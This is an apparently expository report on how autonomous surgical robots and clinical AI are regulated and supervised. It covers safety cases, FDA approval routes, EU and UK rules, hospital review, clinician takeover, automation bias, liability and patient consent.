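The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case shows reviewers what each test report supports, which they often have to work out for themselves. The nuclear and offshore oil industries adopted safety cases after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform. According to the Wikipedia article *Safety case*, FDA issued guidance in 2010 asking infusion pump makers for safety cases.

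Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw an assurance case, has six elements: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications (*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models*, 2026). The sketch below applies them to an imaginary robot that closes clips during gallbladder removal.

| Element | Entry for the clip robot |
|---|---|
| Goal (the claim) | Operations with the robot injure the main bile duct no more often than operations without it |
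| Context | Planned keyhole operations on adults with ordinary anatomy, using one named software version. A surgeon exposes both tubes and confirms each one before the robot clips it |
| Strategy | List every way a clip could harm the patient, and show that each is rare or that someone will catch it |
| Assumptions | The surgeon has a clear view, and the camera is the model used in testing |
| Justification | The surgeon's own injury rate is a fair standard, because without the robot a surgeon would place the clips |
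| Solutions (the evidence) | Test results for each hazard |

Most of the work goes into the hazards. Four of them might look like this.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot aims at the wrong tube | The surgeon rejects nearly every wrong proposal | Simulator sessions in which the robot proposes the wrong tube without warning |
| The tube moves after the surgeon confirms it | The robot cancels the confirmation and asks again | Tests in live animals, with breathing and deliberate tugs on the tissue |
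| The clip does not seal | The surgeon sees this before anyone cuts | Pressure tests on clipped ducts, and trials with faulty clips |
| Power fails while the jaws are on the duct | The jaws open without tearing it | Power cuts at each stage on animal tissue |

A reviewer follows each claim to its evidence and looks for a way it could be false. The first row is the weakest here, because surgeons in a simulator know it is a test and may look harder than they would at the end of a long day. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend addressing such doubts in a separate confidence argument, which explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) points out that the diagram notation by itself gives no reason to think the evidence is sufficient, and that doubt about one piece of evidence can weaken the whole case.

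A safety case can also be written and reviewed without a serious search for hazards. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. It also found that the firm acting as independent adviser had failed to read the reports it was supposed to check, so the firm had no useful effect despite its formal independence. A hospital should ask its reviewers to name hazards that the clip robot's developer left out, because they cannot do so without reading the safety case.

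### The three FDA routes

FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). The class largely determines how a company gets a new device onto the US market.

| | 510(k) clearance | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | Devices similar to one already on the market | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Class III devices |
| What FDA decides | Whether the new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one | Whether FDA's controls make it reasonably safe and effective, and its benefits outweigh its risks | Whether scientific evidence shows that it is safe and effective for its intended use |
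| Clinical evidence | Often none | Where the claim depends on it | Clinical studies, with data on every participant |

For a 510(k), FDA first checks that the new device has the same intended use as an earlier one, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, FDA explains that laboratory tests are often enough to compare the devices, and that requiring clinical data in those cases would conflict with its legal duty to use the least burdensome means. FDA may need clinical data if the new device is for different patients or conditions, if its technology differs, if laboratory and animal tests aren't enough for the comparison, or if a new or greater risk has been found in the predicate.

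Most devices that FDA reviews take this route. Shapiro (2014) put the share at 98% in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of the system. The route makes sense for a new pair of forceps. But small differences can add up over time, since the tenth device may closely resemble the ninth without anyone having compared it with the first. A robot that decides where to clip has the same purpose as a hand-held clip applier, but unlike the applier, it must be able to recognise the duct itself, so FDA would have good grounds to refuse the comparison.

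A company with no suitable predicate can make a De Novo request. One stated aim of the rule that set out this process, FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), was to avoid spending money on full approval where lighter controls are enough. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency treats a request as withdrawn if the company does not let FDA staff inspect the facilities and copy the relevant records.

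If FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for others. Later makers of robots that choose their own clip sites might then only have to show that their robots resemble the first, even if the first maker had to show results in patients. Whether later makers need a trial would depend on the special controls that FDA attaches to the first decision. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the company requesting that decision proposes the initial draft of those controls, so a reviewer should check that they cover the risks of the robot's decisions as well as its hardware.

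Full approval is the strictest route. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* lists requirements that include study protocols, device failures, patient complaints and tables of data from every participant. SEDASYS took this route, as implanted defibrillators do. FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes an approval as "in effect, a private license" to sell one particular device. Even with full approval, the clinical evidence can predate the model being sold. Drugwatch's *Premarket Approval*, a consumer guide, cites a study of implanted heart devices which found that FDA had typically approved about 50 supplements to each original approval and had accepted most new models without new clinical data.

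### Adding AI or autonomy to a device already in use

MedDeviceGuide's *510(k) Submission Guide* notes that a company may decide for itself that a change to a cleared device is too small to need a new submission, provided it documents the decision. Nobody outside the company then reviews the change before the device is used on patients. Larger changes need a new submission to FDA, but the company may be able to use its own older device as the predicate. If the change adds AI, the older device's safety record contains no evidence about it. This gap matters for products such as TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that was named in injury reports after its maker added AI.

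On 4 August 2026 Agler, deputy director of the FDA office for surgical and infection control devices, set out six risks that autonomy may add. Besides errors that nobody can interrupt in time, they are:

- harm to the patient, such as uncontrolled bleeding or the wrong dose of a drug
- failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or a sudden change in the patient
- automation bias, in which clinicians accept the machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong
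- loss of situational awareness, when clinicians who handle the device less stop noticing what is happening
- rejection, when clinicians distrust the system and patients lose its benefits.

Testing the machine alone will not reveal automation bias, lost awareness or rejection, because these concern the people around it. Agler's remedies include human factors testing, in which intended users work with the device under realistic conditions. On 29 May 2026, FDA published final guidance on reporting these tests. Before that, companies could not always tell which devices needed them, particularly for a 510(k), according to Lenz (2026) in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*. FDA's 2023 draft does not count such tests as clinical data, and they are not proof that patients do better.

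Agler also warned that adding autonomy may change a device's class, so that "what was a Class II device may require PMA". A company with a cleared surgical robot could then need a clinical trial instead of a comparison with an older machine. Autonomy does not always require PMA, however. One of Agler's own examples, the surgical robot Maestro, has software that moves the camera by itself to follow an instrument, and FDA cleared it through a 510(k). Clipping the wrong duct does far more harm than aiming a camera badly, so a reviewer should expect stronger evidence for software that clips ducts. Agler advises companies to ask FDA early, and the agency aims to give written feedback on such questions within 70 days.

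#### Approving software changes in advance

Companies update software far more often than they rebuild a robot. *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (epocrates, 2026) summarises work by King's College London researchers, who object that regulators authorise AI devices as they stand at approval, although some keep learning afterwards. The FDA partly addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which let it authorise future changes along with the device.

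*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a working draft by Guzman, Marwaha and other surgeons, describes the plan's three parts. The company lists the changes it intends to make, writes a protocol with acceptance criteria for testing each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. An update that meets the criteria can then go out without another submission.

FDA therefore agrees to the criteria before any results exist. But the company runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed, so hospitals should ask for the results of each update's tests. A plan for the clip robot could reasonably cover retraining the software to work with a new camera, but it should not cover removing the step in which the surgeon confirms the duct. That change would transfer a medical decision to the robot, so FDA should review it separately.

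### Decision-support software that FDA does not review

Some software never reaches FDA at all. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
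3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to them.
4. It lets that professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A machine that acts without a clinician cannot meet these conditions, but an exempt program can still influence an irreversible treatment. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the current guidance, which dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. Under this guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against some programs that fail the third condition because they give a single answer, as long as only one answer is clinically appropriate. One example is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would still oversee the software if it predicted an event in the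 next 24 hours.

The 2022 guidance treated risk scores for particular diseases as devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the old approach held back useful tools without a clear basis in law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, agree that FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software, but they point out that it made the January changes without public comment and worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. FDA also withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software the next day, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

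They worry more when a hospital uses a score to choose patients for surgery, because even an accurate risk score does not show who will benefit. If the FDA does not review the score, the hospital may be the only body that can ask for evidence of a treatment effect.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, assesses most devices above the lowest risk class. It audits the company's design and manufacturing processes and examines the technical and clinical evidence for the device. EU law places closed-loop systems in its highest class if their own measurements largely determine the treatment, whereas the FDA puts the programs that adjust insulin pumps in class II. Devices in the highest EU class normally need a clinical investigation, with exceptions such as some modified versions of a company's existing product.

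A notified body can refuse a company a certificate, but the company chooses the body and pays its fees, so a body known for refusing could lose customers. National authorities supervise these bodies partly for that reason. The FDA also charges companies fees, but they cannot choose another agency to review a US application.

The EU's AI Act will add a duty of human oversight for AI in devices that need a notified body. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, recognise when it is behaving oddly, override it and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July moved the Act's high-risk duties, including this one, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built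 into products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from most of these duties, so the date may change again or cease to matter.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under device rules from 2002, and approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so a British hospital may rely on a certificate from a notified body abroad. The 2002 rules put much medical software in the lowest class, where makers certify it themselves, and the MHRA has said it wants to move many of these products into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

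### What a hospital has to check

A hospital has to test a device with its own cameras, staff and patients, because no regulator does this. It usually divides the work among committee review, local testing and credentialing.

The committee decides which actions the system may take and approves the operating envelope. It should include a theatre nurse, an engineer, a surgeon who will not use the robot, and at least one person from outside the hospital. If the hospital is using the device to answer a research question, an ethics committee must also approve the study. In England, national standards require suppliers of health software and the hospitals that install it to each write a clinical safety case, which the committee can challenge.

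Local testing should concentrate on whatever differs from the maker's tests, such as a different endoscope or sicker patients. It should start with silent running, in which the software processes live cases without affecting care. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that only 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Those models mostly advise clinicians, and a hospital that lets software act on patients has less excuse for skipping local tests.

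Before a hospital permits a surgeon to use the clip robot, she should have to show that she can spot when the robot's proposal is wrong and finish the operation by hand. An experienced user should watch her first cases. The company may offer its own training certificate, but it profits from every surgeon who passes, so the hospital needs a separate test.

A single hospital's review cannot find rare harms because it covers too few operations. A hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year would expect only one or two bile duct injuries, so a year of operations would not show whether a robot had doubled the rate. Hospitals can partly solve this by pooling their records and by requiring the company, in the purchase contract, to report failures at other sites. A hospital that has advertised the robot to patients also has a stake in the review's outcome, which is why the outside member matters.

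### Site-specific permission and licences for clinical AI

*ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs (Eide and Holt, 2026), proposes that each permission should cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. An independent body would first test the whole system against any minimum scores published in advance. The site would then grant provisional permission, and the robot would earn full permission through supervised work. A robot with permission to carry supplies in a warehouse would have to start the process again in a care home.

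Tying permission to a site is sensible, because the staff and equipment are part of what makes a system safe. The case for the proposed numbers is much weaker, and Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated them. For a robot with limited autonomy working near patients, they suggest at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in 400 hours, which is too short a record to exclude a true rate four times as high. They would also let robots perform clinical actions only as instruments under continuous supervision. If hospitals applied that limit to every device, it would rule out insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators, which help patients because nobody has to watch them. Wybe Labs designed both the test and the permission scheme, so someone else should judge whether they work.

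Guzman and colleagues would keep the FDA's existing review routes but sort surgical technology into three tiers of risk. They would require randomised trials for the top tier, which includes anything that can start an irreversible action on its own. That is a good dividing line, but they blur it by also putting Versius, a robot that a surgeon steers from a console, in the top tier. If they sorted actions instead of products, a robot with automatic clipping would need a trial for the clipping but not for the movements the surgeon controls.

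Other proposals would license the software itself, as Yang and colleagues suggested for highly autonomous surgical robots. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. A licence could add things that device approval often lacks, including a defined scope of practice, a period of supervised work and regular renewal. But a medical exam is a poor test of software. A doctor who answers hard questions correctly can usually be trusted with easy ones, while a program may pass the exam and then fail because a hospital records weight in different units. Any licence would need tests designed for such failures. It would also need a named body responsible for those tests, to avoid disputes like the one over who reviewed the software in Utah's prescription pilot.

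### Does layered review delay useful devices?

Each added reviewer takes time, and patients can suffer while they wait. FDA's target for a De Novo decision is 150 days, not counting up to 180 days for the company to answer questions. Guzman and colleagues warn of bottlenecks if every software improvement needs a new submission.

Delaying a surgical robot for extra review could harm patients. Suppose that surgeons remove 100,000 gallbladders a year and injure the bile duct in 0.5% of cases, or 500 patients. If the robot would halve that rate, a year's delay would leave 250 patients with injuries it could have prevented. If the robot would double the rate, a year of use before anyone noticed would cause 500 extra injuries. Releasing it without the extra review is better only if the chance that it halves the rate exceeds two in three, since 250 × 2/3 equals 500 × 1/3. Results from eight animal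 organs cannot justify that much confidence. A good trial might, and a further year of review would then do more harm than good.

The objection is strongest when reviewers repeat one another's work. A hospital need not repeat the maker's pressure tests on clips if it can read the results. With research approval, it could run the system silently while the FDA examines the application, so both finish at about the same time. Reviewers can also move faster when an error would be visible and reversible, as with a camera robot. For a robot that cuts a duct, they should take the time to examine every failed attempt, because the cut cannot be reversed.

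## Keeping the clinician in command

Reviewers cannot foresee every patient, so hospitals usually put a clinician in charge of a machine that acts on patients. To have control, she must not only be named as the supervisor in the operating envelope but also be able to see what the machine is doing, know when it is wrong, and step in before it harms the patient.

### Three ways to supervise

A clinician can approve each action in advance, watch the machine and stop it when necessary, or audit what it did afterwards.

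| | Approving each action | Supervising with power to stop | Auditing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician must see | The proposed action on a clear view of the patient | What the machine is doing and what it will do next | Every action, every decision not to act, and how the patient fared |
| The clinician must know | What a wrong proposal looks like | What normal progress looks like, and when it is too late to stop | What the right decision would have been, from a source other than the machine |
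| The clinician must be able to | Refuse, and do the step another way | Stop the machine and finish the job by hand | Change the limits or switch the system off |
| Example | A robot that cuts out kidney tumours | A robot that mills bone | An implanted defibrillator |

Approval gives the most control, provided the clinician examines the patient's anatomy and not just the machine's label for it. If a green outline marked "cystic duct" covers the tissue on the screen, the surgeon can only trust the outline. She may also make the same mistake as the robot. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* cites a 2003 report that traced bile duct injuries to the mental shortcuts surgeons use to interpret what they see. A surgeon who has already mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct will probably welcome a display that agrees with her. It is safer for her to point out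 the duct before the robot shows its choice.

Supervisors can also start approving plans out of habit. The supervisor of the kidney robot rejected 20 cutting plans, which shows that the supervisor was checking them. If a supervisor never rejects a plan, the hospital should find out whether the robot's plans are all sound or the supervisor has stopped checking.

Supervision with the power to stop the system suits actions made up of many small movements, because nobody could approve each one. The clinician needs to see the next movement as well as the current one, because the tool may already have gone through the tissue by the time a mistake is visible. She also needs to be free of other duties, and someone in the room needs to be able to finish the operation if she stops the system partway through.

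Auditing past prescriptions can protect future patients, but not the patients who have already received them. Suppose software renews 1,000 prescriptions a week and gets 1% of them wrong. A doctor who checks 20 at random each week has an 82% chance of finding no errors in a given week, and after four weeks about 40 patients will have had a wrong renewal. Auditors can catch more errors by checking the riskiest prescriptions as well as a random sample. They should also record their own decisions before seeing the software's, because agreement rates, like those from Utah's renewal pilot, mean little if the doctor already knows the software's answer.

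### How long a takeover takes

Takeover has four steps. If a robot's clip applier drifts towards an artery, the surgeon has to notice the drift, understand its cause, decide whether to intervene, and act. The surgeon has to complete all four before the patient is harmed.

Clinicians can be slow to notice a change on a monitor. In *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays* (1993), Loeb changed a number on the monitor during real operations and timed how long trainee anaesthetists took to respond. They took about a minute on average, and some changes went unnoticed for more than five minutes. A healthy adult who stops breathing after breathing ordinary air can run dangerously short of oxygen within a minute or two. A sedation machine needs an alarm because a busy doctor may not look at the screen in time. Giving the patient oxygen beforehand can also extend the safe period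 to several minutes.

People respond faster to an alarm, and the most thorough measurements come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take back control. But in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator who could take over at their own pace took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping gives drivers at least 10 seconds before the car begins an emergency stop.

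These times may overstate how quickly people are ready to take over, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong. A surgeon who did the same with an instrument inside a patient could tear tissue.

In surgery, acting may be the slowest step, because staff sometimes have to move the robot before anyone can reach the patient. Suppose a surgeon needs 10 seconds to notice a bleed, 15 to find its source, 5 to decide on open surgery and 90 to clear the robot and get her hands to the vessel. At 200 ml a minute, the patient would lose 400 ml of blood in those two minutes. Rehearsing the robot's removal could save 45 seconds, compared with perhaps five for a better alarm.

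Those figures are invented, so a hospital has to time the steps with its own staff in its own theatre. It should plan around its slower responders, since some staff will take longer than the average. If the slower responders cannot take over in the time available, the hospital should not count supervision as a safeguard. It needs to slow the machine down, require approval before each action, or keep the action out of the envelope.

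### Loss of skill

A clinician may lose the ability to take over if a machine does most of the work. A surgeon who is responsible for 50 gallbladder removals a year and leaves nine in ten to a robot will do only five by hand. The operations she has to take over will also tend to be the hard ones, because a robot is more likely to fail on those.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel while software marks possible polyps on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 done without AI in a similar period afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that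 can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. These later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment for age and sex missed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this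 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors. But the trial is too small to settle the matter. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

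In a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors, detection without AI did not decline either, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI, and suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. The study did not randomise patients, so those examined without AI may have had more cancer.

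Colonoscopy software has not been shown to erode doctors' skill, though it might. The risk could be greater with a surgical robot, because a surgeon watching a robot practises neither the movements nor the decisions behind them, while doctors using colonoscopy software still handle the instrument themselves. A hospital can require each supervising surgeon to do a minimum number of operations by hand, and can track the results of those operations separately.

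### Automation bias

Even a skilled clinician may accept a wrong answer that she could have corrected. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

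Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in gave an average score of 84.9% to physicians who received the unaltered advice and 73.3% to those who received the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians did not have to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

Only half of the cases contained errors, so an average loss of 14 points implies a loss of about 28 points on those cases, if both groups did equally well on the rest. The comparison group had good advice, so some of the gap is help that the other group did not receive. The trial therefore does not show that bad advice is worse than no advice.

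The result is still a reason for caution about relying on human approval. These physicians had recent training, more than 12 minutes per case and no patient in front of them, yet they missed many errors. AHRQ, a US government agency that studies healthcare quality, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

Warnings tied to the individual case may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations each physician received were flawed. One group also saw the program's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other AI models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians saw both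 cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light could also show green for a wrong answer if all the models made the same mistake.

### When overriding makes things worse

Clinicians also reject correct advice. Suppose a supervisor corrects 80% of a machine's errors but also replaces 5% of its correct recommendations with wrong ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 recommendations.

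| Machine's accuracy | Errors if nobody intervenes | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 65 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 48 | 58 |
| 99% | 10 | 8 | 50 | 52 |

A supervisor who improves the results of a mediocre machine makes those of a very good one worse. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a supervisor who prevents a few deaths but causes many small delays may still be worth having.

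Some overrides in hospitals precede harm. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 2,448 drug warnings that clinicians had overridden. They judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The study was observational, so patients whose doctors overrode warnings inappropriately may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that hospitals should reduce inappropriate overrides without banning all overrides, since most were appropriate.

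Doctors can also fail to use good advice without formally overriding it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on written cases than physicians using conventional resources, but giving physicians access to the model did not significantly improve their scores. A recent *JAMA* essay, as described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors, it also outperforms doctors working with AI.

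That argument depends on the word "consistently". In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, which used written sepsis cases, the model recommended the optimal treatment less often than physicians chose it without the model's help. A hospital cannot assume that either the doctor or the machine should always prevail, so its staff need a rule for when the two disagree.

### A rule for disagreement

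1. If the clinician doubts an irreversible action, or the machine's checks warn against it, and the patient can safely wait, nobody proceeds until someone has checked. The team takes the option it can reverse in the meantime.
2. If the patient cannot wait, or the check settles nothing, follow whichever side has relevant information that the other lacks. The clinician should be able to say what hers is.
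3. If neither side has such information, choose the option that would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong. If the harms are about equal, follow whichever has the better record in cases of this kind.

Experienced surgeons sometimes sense that something is wrong before they can explain it, so unease is enough to pause an action. Making a machine go beyond a tested limit removes a protection, so it requires a reason that a colleague could check.

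#### A surgeon who doubts a navigation display

A navigation system tracks a surgeon's instrument and shows its position on an earlier scan. Suppose that, during sinus surgery, the display shows the instrument's tip well clear of the carotid artery, but the surgeon thinks the bone in front of her looks too close to the artery.

The display shows structures hidden from the surgeon behind the bone, but she can see the tissue as it is now and may know that someone has bumped the tracker on the patient's head. Cutting the artery could kill the patient, while pausing takes a few minutes, so she should stop and touch the probe to a landmark she can identify with certainty. If the display shows the tip a few millimetres from that landmark, the display is no longer aligned, and she should realign it or continue without it.

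If the display matches the landmark, the surgeon still doesn't have to cut. The alignment could be accurate at the front of the nose and wrong deeper in, so she can check a second landmark or take a new scan. If doubt remains and the operation is not urgent, she should leave that piece of bone alone.

The same rule applies when the surgeon feels confident but the display warns that the artery is close. She should stop and check, because a needless pause does far less harm than a wrong cut.

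#### A doctor who wants to exceed a dose limit

Suppose an infusion pump blocks a morphine dose above a well-validated limit, and the doctor wants to override it. An overdose can stop the patient's breathing. Too small a dose leaves the patient in pain for longer, but the doctor can usually correct that within minutes. The limit should therefore stand unless the doctor has information that the pump lacks.

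If the patient has taken high doses of opioids for cancer pain for months, the dose limit may be too low, because it was tested on patients without that tolerance. The doctor can then justify an override, preferably after a colleague has confirmed the drug history. She should raise the dose in steps, with someone watching the patient's breathing. If her only reason is that the patient is in severe pain, she has not shown that a higher dose is safe. In that case, she can try another painkiller or call a specialist.

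The dose a doctor typed into the pump may differ from the dose she thinks she typed. If she entered 50 mg when she meant 5 mg, she will feel sure that the dose is reasonable, and pressing "override" will deliver ten times what she intended. The pump should make her enter the dose again before it accepts an override.

### Who is liable when something goes wrong

A doctor who expects to be sued for disagreeing with a machine may follow it even when the rule favours her own judgement. The law here is unsettled. Hashimoto and colleagues write that the surgeon remains the final decision-maker and can be negligent if she follows advice that a reasonably careful surgeon would recognise as wrong. They note that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. A developer may be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn users about known limits, and a hospital may be liable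 for installing an unsuitable system or failing to maintain it.

#### What mock jurors decide

Rejecting AI advice is also legally risky. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note that lay jurors in US experiments were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations. For one of these experiments, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient was harmed. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care were blamed less than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not similarly protected.

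Radiologists face the same problem when AI flags something they judge normal. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that mock jurors were harder on a radiologist who missed an abnormality if the AI had found it. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed, half the jurors sided with the patient, but a third did when the researchers told them how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong.

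The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 people read about a radiologist who found no bleed on a scan that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she looked both before and after. She reached the same conclusion in both stories, so the extra look made her seem more careful but did not improve her accuracy.

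These participants read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. Many countries also do not use juries for such claims. The findings still suggest that a doctor should record her own judgement before seeing the system's output and, if she then overrules it, any information she had that the system lacked. The hospital should keep a record of the system's error rates, which may matter later in court.

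#### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who barely controlled it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The kidney robot could put its supervisor in this position. The supervisor has at most three seconds to stop a bad cut, and that time does not help if the tumour is hidden.

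Naming such a person as the supervisor protects the manufacturer more than the patient. It can also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to fix the machine, because the manufacturer isn't held liable when it fails. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm. A surgeon should answer for approving a clip on a duct she could plainly see was the wrong one. The manufacturer should answer for a controller that moves the clip after she has approved its position. The hospital should answer for assigning her to watch two robots at once.

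#### Makers who accept liability

Some companies accept liability for what their products do on their own. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist reading them, says it takes responsibility for the diagnosis. The company behind Utah's prescription pilot has taken out malpractice insurance for its software. The American Medical Association supports this approach, arguing that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk of failure and should carry insurance for it.

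Accepting liability gives a company a financial reason to find errors and keep its product within tested limits. But it does not make the product safe, since a company may decide that paying claims costs less than fixing a rare fault. Accepting liability is also simpler for a diagnosis than for an operation, where the surgeon, the assistants and the robot can all contribute to one injury.

A hospital should read the contract before relying on a maker's promise to accept liability. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that companies may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses, which can pass the cost of a claim to the hospital. The most important terms are those on when the surgeon takes over from the robot. If the maker's liability ends when the robot sounds an alarm, a surgeon who needs 20 seconds to take over is responsible for 20 seconds in which she has no control. The maker should stay liable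 until she has had a realistic time to take over, based on the times the hospital measured in rehearsal.

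## Obtaining the patient's consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission before starting a robot, even if the surgeon is ready to stop it. Consent is valid only if the patient can understand and weigh the choice, knows enough about it, and decides without pressure. It must also cover what is actually done. For example, a patient who agreed that her surgeon would clip a duct has not clearly agreed to let a machine do it.

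### Two tests of disclosure

Courts have argued most about how much a doctor must tell the patient. The older test requires the doctor to say what a reasonable doctor would say, while the newer one requires her to say what a reasonable patient would want to know. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that US states are split roughly evenly between the two tests, but adds that the difference can be less clear in practice.

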